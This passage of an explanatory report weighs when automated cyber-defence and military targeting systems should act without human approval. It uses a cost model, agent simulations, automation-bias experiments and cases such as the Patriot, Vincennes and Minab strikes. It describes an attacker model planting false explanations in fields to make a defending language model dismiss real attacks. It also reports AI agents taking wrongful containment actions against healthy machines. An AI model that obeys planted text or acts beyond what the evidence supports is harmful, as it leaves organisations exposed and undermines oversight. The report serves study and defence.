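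Many military approvals take months. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported on a Pentagon memo of 28 September that tells officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks. One of its aims is to cut the time for security approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks. Faster approval matters because a base that waits eight months for permission to use a jammer can't defend itself with it during that time. But a reviewer with two weeks can still read the test results, question the engineers and refuse approval, while the officer with 35 seconds can do none of this for twenty drones.

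## When waiting for approval costs more than a mistaken response

Even when there is time to ask a person for approval, asking is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. An analyst with 22 minutes has time to approve isolating a laptop, but the intruder keeps working in the meantime, and the analyst may wrongly refuse.

### A rule for a single alarm

Suppose security software raises an alarm and proposes an action. Six quantities matter, and the costs can be in any unit.

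| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ | Chance that the alarm is right | 0.9 |
| $W$ | Cost of a wrongful action | To be found |
| $D$ | Cost of delaying the response to a real attack | 2 |
| $L$ | Cost of a real attack that nobody answers | 100 |
| $h$ | Chance that the reviewer stops a wrongful action | 0.7 |
| $r$ | Chance that the reviewer refuses a right action | 0.05 |

If the software acts at once, it does harm only when the alarm is wrong, so the expected cost is $(1-p)W$. If it waits for approval, a real attack costs $D$ when the reviewer approves the response and $L$ when the reviewer refuses it. A false alarm costs $W$ when the reviewer misses the mistake. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

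$$p[(1-r)D + rL] + (1-p)(1-h)W$$

Approval pays when this is less than $(1-p)W$, which simplifies to

$$(1-p)hW > p[(1-r)D + rL]$$

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm the review causes. With the example values, the left side is 0.07$W$ and the right side is 0.9 × (1.9 + 5) = 6.21. Approval therefore reduces overall harm only if $W$ exceeds about 89, which means a wrongful action has to be nearly as bad as an unanswered attack. If the reviewer stops only 20% of wrongful actions, the threshold rises to about 310.

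| Change to the example | Approval pays if $W$ exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 89 |
| The reviewer decides instantly ($D$ = 0) | 64 |
| The reviewer refuses half as many right actions ($r$ = 0.025) | 57 |
| The reviewer stops few wrongful actions ($h$ = 0.2) | 310 |
| Only half of alarms are right ($p$ = 0.5) | 10 |
| Nearly all alarms are right ($p$ = 0.99) | 976 |
| Waiting is as bad as not responding ($D$ = 100) | 1,286 |

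In this example, wrong refusals do more harm than delay. Halving them lowers the threshold further than making the reviewer instantaneous.

An action that the company can undo quickly has a low $W$. If $W$ is 1 for wrongly isolating an office laptop and 500 for wrongly isolating a pump server, the software should isolate the laptop at once but ask a person before isolating the server. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an automated security operations centre, follows much the same rule as Ghanem, but has a second AI agent check reversible actions before they are carried out.

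A weak reviewer makes approval less useful, but that doesn't make it safe to act without approval. A third option is to ignore the alarm, which has an expected loss of $pL$ = 90. Acting without approval is worse than ignoring the alarm once $W$ exceeds 900. Seeking approval is the best of the three options when $W$ is between 89 and about 2,790 with the better reviewer, or between 310 and about 1,050 with the weaker one. Above the relevant range, nobody should take the action on this evidence, even with approval.

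### Estimating the quantities

Software may misjudge its own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which studies when language models should hand a decision to a person, proves for a simpler version of the rule that an agent's expected costs rise as its estimate of its accuracy gets further from the truth. If the water company's software is right 90% of the time but estimates 99%, it will apply a threshold of 976 instead of 89 and isolate the pump server without asking. The company should therefore measure $p$ from past alarms.

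Approvals help supply that record, a benefit the rule leaves out. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes automating a type of action only after an unbroken run of clean approvals, and never automating unrecoverable actions. It calculates that software agents would need 965 approvals on average before they could change business logic without approval.

The analyst's success rate, $h$, is harder to measure. A company could plant errors and count how many the analyst stops, but the analyst may be worse at noticing the software's own errors, especially after reading its verdict. Ghanem proposes measuring this difference by dividing the analyst's miss rate for the software's own errors by their miss rate for planted ones. If the analyst misses 30% of planted errors and the ratio is 2, they miss 60% of the software's own errors, so the true $h$ is 0.4 and the threshold is 155.

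The harm from delay also depends on how many requests arrive together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for checking documents and notes that a practical version may need to include queues. *Queue & AI* (2026) takes into account that time spent reviewing one case makes the others wait. Suppose twenty requests reach one analyst together, and each place in the queue adds 2 to the harm from delay. The threshold is 89 for the first request but about 550 for the twentieth. During a saturation attack, the analyst should see only the requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

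### An experiment with automatic containment

Few experiments count both the attacks a defence contains and its wrongful actions. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counts both in a simulation based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulated organisation had 200 people and 343 managed devices. It faced 73 attacks, including stolen sessions and insiders abusing emergency access, amid harmless activity that looked similar.

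Detection software combined suspicious events into alerts, and a language model classified each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review. Canale then used these classifications to simulate three response policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert, after a delay based on working hours. Under the second, the software isolated the machine or account at once if the model was at least 80% confident that the alert was malicious, closed alerts classified as benign, and sent the rest to a person. The third policy required 95% confidence for isolation.

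| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment at 80% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16, of which 2 were wrongful |

The faster policy contained fewer attacks because it also dismissed alerts without asking anyone. When the model mistook an attack for harmless activity, the software closed the alert and no analyst saw it. In Canale's tests of the model on the same simulated attacks, these dismissals removed every alert for between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks. The other 34 attacks never raised an alert, so none of the policies could have contained them.

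The experiment therefore doesn't show that acting without approval contains fewer attacks. A better policy might isolate machines immediately when the model assigns a high probability to an attack, and send all remaining alerts to an analyst. It would presumably contain the same 17 attacks quickly, and most of the other 15 after an analyst had reviewed them. But analysts would have to review perhaps 60 alerts a day instead of six.

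Canale also tested a less demanding way to limit dismissals. The highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only if it was at least 90% confident. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day across three simulated worlds, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks whose outcome depended on its decision. In three new worlds, it dismissed four of 23 such attacks.

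The stricter containment policy took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. If all the other actions targeted real attacks, it avoided 0.7 wrongful actions a day but also omitted 1.3 useful ones. Whether that is better overall depends on how the harm from a wrongful action compares with the harm from omitting a useful one, which Canale did not estimate.

The results probably overstate how well the human policy performs, since Canale gives the simulated reviewer a delay but no error rate. The median times also cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show that automation would contain the same attack 20 minutes sooner.

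The simulation also favours automation because it contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real organisation of 200 people would face. Two in 16 actions were wrongful, so $p$ is about 0.875 and, with the other example values, the threshold is 69. If attacks were ten times rarer and harmless lookalikes just as common, the software would take 1.4 right actions and two wrongful ones a day. The threshold would then fall to about 7, and approval would be worthwhile even for fairly minor actions.

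### Other measurements

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) found more frequent mistakes. Four leading models of the time each handled 40 simulated intrusions, in which an attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data. They had 15 steps to investigate each intrusion, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts.

| Model | Average step of first containment | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrongful action |
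| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% |

All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also acted against healthy targets. They took roughly 0.43 wrong actions for each right one, so about 70% of their actions were right, compared with nearly 90% in Canale's simulation. With the other example values, the threshold is about 23.

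Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited longest and made the fewest mistakes, but contained nothing in 15 of its 40 incidents. Gathering more evidence involves the same trade-off as asking for approval, but it can be much quicker. The models took between 46% and 63% of their containment actions before fetching trusted evidence about the target. Requiring them to fetch it first would probably prevent some mistakes without having to wait for a person.

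Barnes's scoring penalised wrongful actions but not missed containment, so the results are better evidence about the harm from acting than the harm from waiting. Newer models may also show more restraint.

Security companies report fast responses on real networks. Microsoft reports that its Defender software isolated a compromised machine at the company QNET 128 seconds after the first high-severity alert, before the attacker's next program could establish itself. Microsoft (2026) also describes an attack on a large educational institution in which Defender intervened before the attacker deployed ransomware. *Does Sophos' Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos achieved automated responses in 89 seconds, and that AI resolved 52% of cases in its monitoring service without a person.

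These cases are good evidence that automatic containment can stop real attacks, but weak evidence about its overall value, because a company tends to publicise its successes and a response time doesn't show how many healthy machines the software cut off. A high share of cases resolved by AI can also hide real attacks that the AI dismissed, as happened in Canale's simulation.

The software itself is fast. A prototype in *AgentSOC* (2026) completed its reasoning in about half a second, and a full response in SENTINEL-RL took about six seconds. AgentSOC leaves approval to a person but ranks the options by their likely effect on the business, which gives the approver a rough estimate of $W$.

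AI can also improve the human review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts working with and without a product from Dropzone AI in simulated investigations. Those with it were 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurate. If such help reduced $D$ to 1 and $r$ to 0.025, and raised $h$ to 0.8, the threshold would fall from 89 to 39. Faster and more accurate reviewers make approval worthwhile for more actions, so better AI can strengthen the case for human approval as well as the case for removing it.

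### Attackers who provoke the response

An attacker may deliberately cause false alarms, which the rule treats as accidents. Enriquez tested this against Defender in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Enriquez set up a small network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working through several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the local administrator's, which left the network's central login system inaccessible, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

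A very high confidence threshold doesn't prevent this. Cybersecurity News reports that Defender's automatic containment acts only above 99.99% confidence, but Enriquez reached the threshold by producing activity that looked hostile. If a real attacker had taken over those accounts, the alarms would have been correct. The simple rule leaves out the harm that acting on a correct alarm can do when the attacker wants the defence to disable the accounts. A reviewer could have disabled the other 17 accounts and dealt with the administrator's separately.

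The attack also changes how much harm each action can do. Disabling one employee's account is a nuisance, but disabling the account that could restore the others may stop the whole company. Microsoft explains that automatic device isolation is time-limited and that operators can release it at any time. These safeguards keep $W$ low only while an operator can still log in.

Microsoft declined to comment to CSO Online on the paper. The company recommends leaving automatic containment on, because even minutes of extra access can help an attacker. It also recommends excluding particular users or devices where necessary. Excluding the administrator's account would have prevented the worst result in Enriquez's test, but an attacker could then target that account.

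Even a correct automated response can confuse a security team. In an incident in spring 2025, an employee entered a password on a fake website, and Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The security team didn't realise Defender had done this and thought the attack was spreading, so they called in senior managers. A clear message about what the software had done might have avoided most of the disruption.

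Attackers can also flood the reviewer with false alarms. Suppose the water company gets ten alarms, of which nine are right, and an attacker adds 90 false ones. Only 9% of the alarms are now right. If the cost of delay stays the same, the threshold falls from 89 to about 1, so approval is worthwhile for almost every response. But at 30 seconds per decision, one analyst now needs 50 minutes to review all the alarms, up from five minutes for the original ten.

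Other attackers want the software to do nothing. Canale let an attacking model write false explanations into fields it controlled, such as a program name claiming that engineers had authorised an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, these led a smaller Gemini model to dismiss 15 of 27 attacks it had not previously dismissed. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, dismissing four of 24 within four attempts. Attackers can therefore push the software towards either error, and making it slower to isolate machines may also make it easier to trick into waiting.

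### The same mistake on many machines

Judging alarms one at a time can also give the wrong answer when they share a cause. If wrongly isolating one laptop costs 5, the software should isolate it without asking. But if the backup program triggers 300 such alarms, isolating all the laptops may close the office and cost 40,000, or about 133 per laptop. That is above the threshold of 89, so the software should ask first.

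An analyst who recognises the backup program can resolve all 300 alarms together, so the software could isolate the first few laptops immediately and then ask the analyst a single question about the rest. This works less well if an attacker has hidden a few infected machines among the false alarms.

Compounding errors also limit how much automation is worthwhile. In a conceptual model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), when an error costs less than a review on average, some actions are worth automating but not all, because the last actions to be automated add the most harm.

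### Deaths

The rule measures all harms in one unit, and many people refuse to do that with deaths. At the base, however, the calculation only requires comparing two harms. If the officer has time to decide, approval is worth requiring when wrongly shooting at the helicopter is at least 0.89 times as bad as letting a drone through. Anyone who thinks it is at least equally bad should want the shot to require the officer's approval, and can reach that conclusion without assigning a value to a life.

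The comparison is harder when the drone will hit the base before the officer decides. Requiring approval is then better only if shooting at the helicopter is at least about 13 times as bad as letting the drone through. Reasonable people could disagree about this ratio even if they agreed on all the probabilities, because a drone may hit an empty car park or a barracks with thirty people inside. Someone still has to decide whether the guns fire or wait, even if nobody chooses a ratio.

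Some would instead say that no military benefit can outweigh killing civilians by mistake, which makes $W$ infinite. Requiring approval is then not enough, because an officer who stops 70% of wrongful shots still lets 30% through, and 30% of an infinite harm is still infinite. On this view, the guns should not fire anywhere near the helicopter's route, even if an officer approves.

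## Whether people asked to approve machine decisions catch the errors

An officer's approval protects the helicopter only if the officer notices that the guns are about to shoot at it. The earlier calculations assumed that a reviewer stops 70% of wrongful actions. Experiments and accident inquiries suggest that reviewers often stop far fewer, although how an organisation sets up the review makes a large difference.

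### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make a person act on a wrong recommendation, such as firing at a helicopter that the software has misidentified as a drone. It can also make a person do nothing because the software raised no alarm. Requiring approval can only help with wrong recommendations, because when the software misses a drone, the officer receives no request to approve.

People who are asked to approve many requests also stop reading them carefully, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove fatigue, but someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row has little reason to study the next one.

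Rare errors are harder to notice, even for people who are trying. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. If the same holds for approving machine decisions, reviewers will miss a larger share of the remaining errors as the software improves.

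Reviewers also need enough time and information to catch errors. An analyst can't find out in ten seconds whether a colleague moved the nightly backup, and ten minutes won't help if the screen shows only a machine's name and the word "ransomware" and the colleague is asleep.

Finally, people lose skills they don't use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying for any plan that relies on people to take over when the software fails.

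### People who could have refused

Some approvers have the authority to refuse but can't use it in practice. To have a real choice, an officer needs enough time to think, some information independent of the machine's verdict, the skill to interpret that information, and the freedom to refuse without being punished. Approval can become a formality if any one of these is missing. Microsoft's "digital escorts", for example, often lacked the skill.

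A practical test of human approval is whether the person would have acted differently if the recommendation had been wrong. To judge this, an investigator needs a record not only of the person's name and the time, but also of what was on the screen, how long the person looked at it, and what the same person did in other cases, including ones where the recommendation was wrong.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

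In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. The British Ministry of Defence's accident report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructs what happened:

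1. The software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles from around the world, rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have.
2. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power.
3. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.
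4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed that a missile was coming towards them, and they fired.

The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost everything they could see supported the software's classification. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. Waiting a few more seconds might have helped more than a second opinion because, according to the report, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

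On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had wrongly reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that the system was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. An officer ordered the launchers switched to ready, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired. If that account is right, the officer took the last step before the launch without deciding to fire.

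In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor communication between units and largely automatic operation. It recommended giving operators more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If every flight had passed a Patriot radar once, and the software had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms to nine real ones, so a crew told only that the software was 99.99% accurate would trust its alarms far too much.

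### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracks for its crew. The US Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what people in its control room had reported.

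| | What the system recorded | What the crew came to believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and accelerating |
| Identity | A civilian transponder code | An F-14 fighter |
| Route | Inside a civilian air corridor | An attack approach |

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A crew member saw a military code associated with F-14s. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport, because the operator's equipment was still interrogating that area after the airliner had left it. Somebody called out "F-14", and others repeated it. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. An officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and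 the captain acknowledged the remark. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no reply. As the airliner came closer, crew members reported that it was descending, although their screens showed its altitude increasing.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That was much longer than the Patriot crew had, and he could have refused. But he was relying on people who gave him wrong information. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort the data without realising it. It also found that the captain might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's system.

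This is evidence of serious human error, but an automatic system would also have shot down the airliner if its rule was to fire at anything that approached and ignored warnings. The display was partly to blame too, since the large screens didn't show height and crew members had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

The Patriot crew should have been more sceptical of their software, but the Vincennes crew should have paid more attention to theirs. Telling crews in general to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner. A direct link to whoever was controlling the air traffic could have helped in both cases.

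### Experiments on human supervision

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the best-known experiment on automation bias in national security, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system before giving a final answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew more. How often people changed their answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

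The participants were members of the public who had never trained to identify aircraft, so the experiment is better evidence of how ordinary people react to AI than of how often an officer would shoot at a helicopter. People have also had much more experience of AI since then.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated decisions to fire. In total, 558 people briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to launch a missile. A robot or an on-screen agent commented on each choice. Its advice was random, yet people reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell substantially. They had made each choice before hearing the advice, so asking an officer to decide first may not prevent this.

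Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task in which they reviewed AI suggestions. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged, presumably because flagging an error meant extra work. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it. The finding about extra work seems especially relevant to defence. If analysts have to write a report to refuse but can approve with one click, the organisation is giving them an incentive to approve.

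The results for software agents are similar. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people supervise agents that did everyday jobs such as booking flights and paying by card. People could improve the results when the agent had a good plan, but they often trusted plausible plans that were wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. This is dangerous because an organisation that surveyed its reviewers would conclude that the new display had worked.

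Supervision doesn't always make things worse. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysts, as described earlier, were faster and more accurate with AI help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This suggests keeping human approval for questions that people answer well, and weakens the case for asking an officer to re-identify a dot on a radar screen.

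None of these experiments tested trained officers or analysts during a real saturation attack, which might make them more careful or leave them with less attention to spare. The experiments are good evidence that reviewers can fail badly under ordinary conditions, but a base or a water company couldn't take a usable value of $h$ from them.

### The school in Minab

The most important recent case involves planned strikes rather than defence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

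The school had once been part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security writes that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, still labelled the building as part of the military site, and that officers reportedly prepared the strike without comparing this label with current images. Several checks could have caught the error:

| Check | What it could have caught | What reportedly happened |
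| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates to the target database | By 2016, images showed a fence and a separate school entrance | An analyst recorded changes in 2019, in a tool with no link to the database |
| Warnings in the targeting software | The intelligence was years old | Commanders bypassed the warnings |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | New images differed from old ones | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison |
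| Review by civilian-harm staff | Public information showed a school | No such official reviewed the site |
| Maven, the AI-assisted targeting software | The file was out of date | Some staff expected Maven to flag this, and it did not |

The 2019 note comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three people told CNN the warnings were alerts built into the target-development platform, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Former officials described the pre-strike review to Albergotti as standard practice in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

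The other two rows come from Bloomberg's September report on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the report in a newsletter hostile to the administration, and its headline goes further than the findings. According to this summary, cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Investigators blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

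### What part AI played

The targeting data were out of date, and people had several chances to notice. American forces also used Maven, made by the company Palantir, throughout the campaign. It combined radar, satellite and other data into one picture and suggested which units should strike which targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude worked within Maven.

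Whether AI contributed to this mistake is disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list over many years, and thought AI might have caught the error, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These accounts can both be true, since analysts may have put the compound on the list years ago and Maven may have picked it from there in February.

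The disagreement about warnings matters more for human approval. If CNN's sources are right, software warned people that the data were old and they went ahead anyway, which isn't automation bias, and a better warning might not have helped. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff checked less because they assumed Maven would warn them, which is a textbook case of automation bias. Both could have happened if commanders dismissed general warnings about old data while staff further down waited for a specific warning about Minab. The full inquiry might settle this. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data.

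An investigator from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, but the Pentagon has not published it. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* that commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence assessment that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that assessment, and that the failures went back years and needed further examination. President Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very probably right, but that doesn't show that the person had enough time or information to decide well.

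The lack of time was largely a choice, as in other planned strikes. The compound had been in the database for years, so officers could have checked it before the war began.

### The September hearing

The strike became a symbol of wider worry about military AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, which it announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI takes on more of the work of finding targets and leaves less time to intervene. The concern covered both autonomous weapons and software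 that only recommends targets.

Three months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium might have slowed the campaign enough for someone to check the school. But it would not have corrected the database, and a person working from the same outdated label could have chosen the same building.

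Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, proposes redesigning oversight instead. Summers accepts that Western armed forces can't keep their present standard of human review at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay human. British targeting doctrine already separates the legal adviser's question of whether a strike would be lawful from the policy adviser's question of whether it would be wise. Software may be able to check a building for a new fence much faster than either adviser, but it is a poor substitute for the policy adviser.

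### Fewer requests and planted errors

Suppose the water company's software makes 1,000 requests a month, of which ten are wrong. If Wolfe's results apply, an analyst who reads them all misses 30% of the errors and catches seven. Now suppose the company sends the analyst only the 80 riskiest requests, and these contain eight of the errors. With errors in 10% of the requests, the analyst misses 16% of the eight and catches between six and seven. The analyst catches nearly as many errors while reading less than a tenth of the requests, and can spend much longer on each one. But nobody sees the other two errors, so this works only if the unreviewed requests are for actions that are easy to undo.

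The company could also plant errors. Adding 100 wrong requests to the original 1,000 would raise the share of errors from 1% to 10%, and the analyst would catch 8.4 of the ten real ones on average instead of seven. At 30 seconds per request, the extra work takes 50 minutes a month. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. But these catch rates come from Wolfe's participants, who were searching pictures, and nobody has shown that they apply to security alerts. The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, or the analyst will learn to spot only the planted ones. Planting any during a saturation attack would be foolish, because each one takes time from a real decision.

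An agent can also ask a person for information instead of approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes checkpoints at which an agent pauses to get a person's permission, clarification or other input. An analyst can answer "May I isolate these 300 laptops?" with a quick yes, but answering "Did anyone move the backup to this afternoon?" requires them to supply a fact that the software lacks. This approach is promising, though the paper doesn't test whether it catches more errors.

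### Evidence the machine did not supply

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. Among 199 participants, measures such as making them decide before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance more than showing them the AI's explanation did. Participants also liked these measures least, so analysts who can choose their own software settings will probably turn such measures off.

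The incidents suggest that independent information matters more than extra thought. The Patriot crew lacked a reliable picture of friendly aircraft, so they could have thought harder about the track on their screen and still concluded that it was a missile. At Minab, the file contained only an old satellite image, and a current one would have been more useful than another signature.

An AI system can supply some of this evidence. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Palantir has added a Maven function that looks for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This check is useful if it compares the file with new images or public records. If it only rereads the same database, it will probably confirm the same mistake.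 It may also encourage people to leave the checking to Maven, as Bloomberg's sources described.

### Training and a second reviewer

General training in AI seems to do little to help people catch a machine's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult a language model's advice on six cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was correct.

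More specific training may do better. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught people about automation bias before they monitored a simulated flight. Participants then followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer, but they missed as many of the problems it failed to report. The officer at the base may therefore learn more from practising with recordings in which the software mistakes a helicopter for a drone than from a course on how AI works.

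The same experiment compared individuals with crews of two, and the crews made as many errors. This weakens the case for two-person approval. If two reviewers each caught 70% of errors independently, together they would catch 91%. But if the second goes along with the first, they still catch only 70%, and the delay gives an attacker more time. Two reviewers also refuse more of the right actions. If each independently refuses 5% of them and either can block an action, nearly 10% are refused. By the earlier cost rule, a fully independent second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrongful action costs more than about 200, even if the second review takes no extra time.

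Two-person approval should therefore work best when the reviewers see different evidence and record their answers separately. At the base, one officer could watch the radar while the other talks to air traffic control. If both officers look at the same screen, the second approval mostly protects against one of them being malicious or pressing the wrong key.

### Counting refusals

An organisation can easily count how often its reviewers refuse requests, and a rate of zero over thousands of requests should worry it. But the rate alone is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. In the earlier example, 10% of requests are wrong, and the reviewer refuses 70% of those and 5% of the right ones, which is 11.5% of all requests. Someone who refused 11.5% of requests at random would have the same refusal rate but would stop only 11.5% of the errors.

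The company therefore needs to know which requests were wrong. It can find out by planting errors, checking a random sample of approvals afterwards, and running drills like those used for Kang and colleagues' intervention probability. It should also record how long each decision took. An analyst who approves 50 requests in two minutes spends 2.4 seconds on each, which is too short to read them.

These measurements can do harm if managers turn them into targets. An analyst who must refuse at least 5% of requests will refuse sound ones when too few are wrong, which could leave infected machines connected during a real attack. Managers would do better to reward analysts for catching planted errors and to make refusing a request as quick as approving it.

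## What testing before deployment can show

If reviewers miss a third of the software's errors, the number that get through depends mostly on how many the software makes. Engineers can often measure the rate of accidental errors accurately, but an enemy will look for situations the engineers did not test.

### Six stages

| Stage | At the base | At the water company | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
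| Simulation | The software faces thousands of computer-generated raids | The software faces simulated intrusions on a model network | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Controlled trial | Crews fly real drones and a helicopter over a test range | Engineers release ransomware on a sealed-off copy of the network | Situations nobody thought to stage |
| Red team | Specialists play the enemy and try to make the guns fire at the wrong thing | Hired intruders try to hide from the software or provoke it | Attacks beyond the team's skill, time or budget |
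| Shadow mode | The software picks targets, but only the officer controls the guns | The software proposes isolations that it can't carry out | What happens after the software acts |
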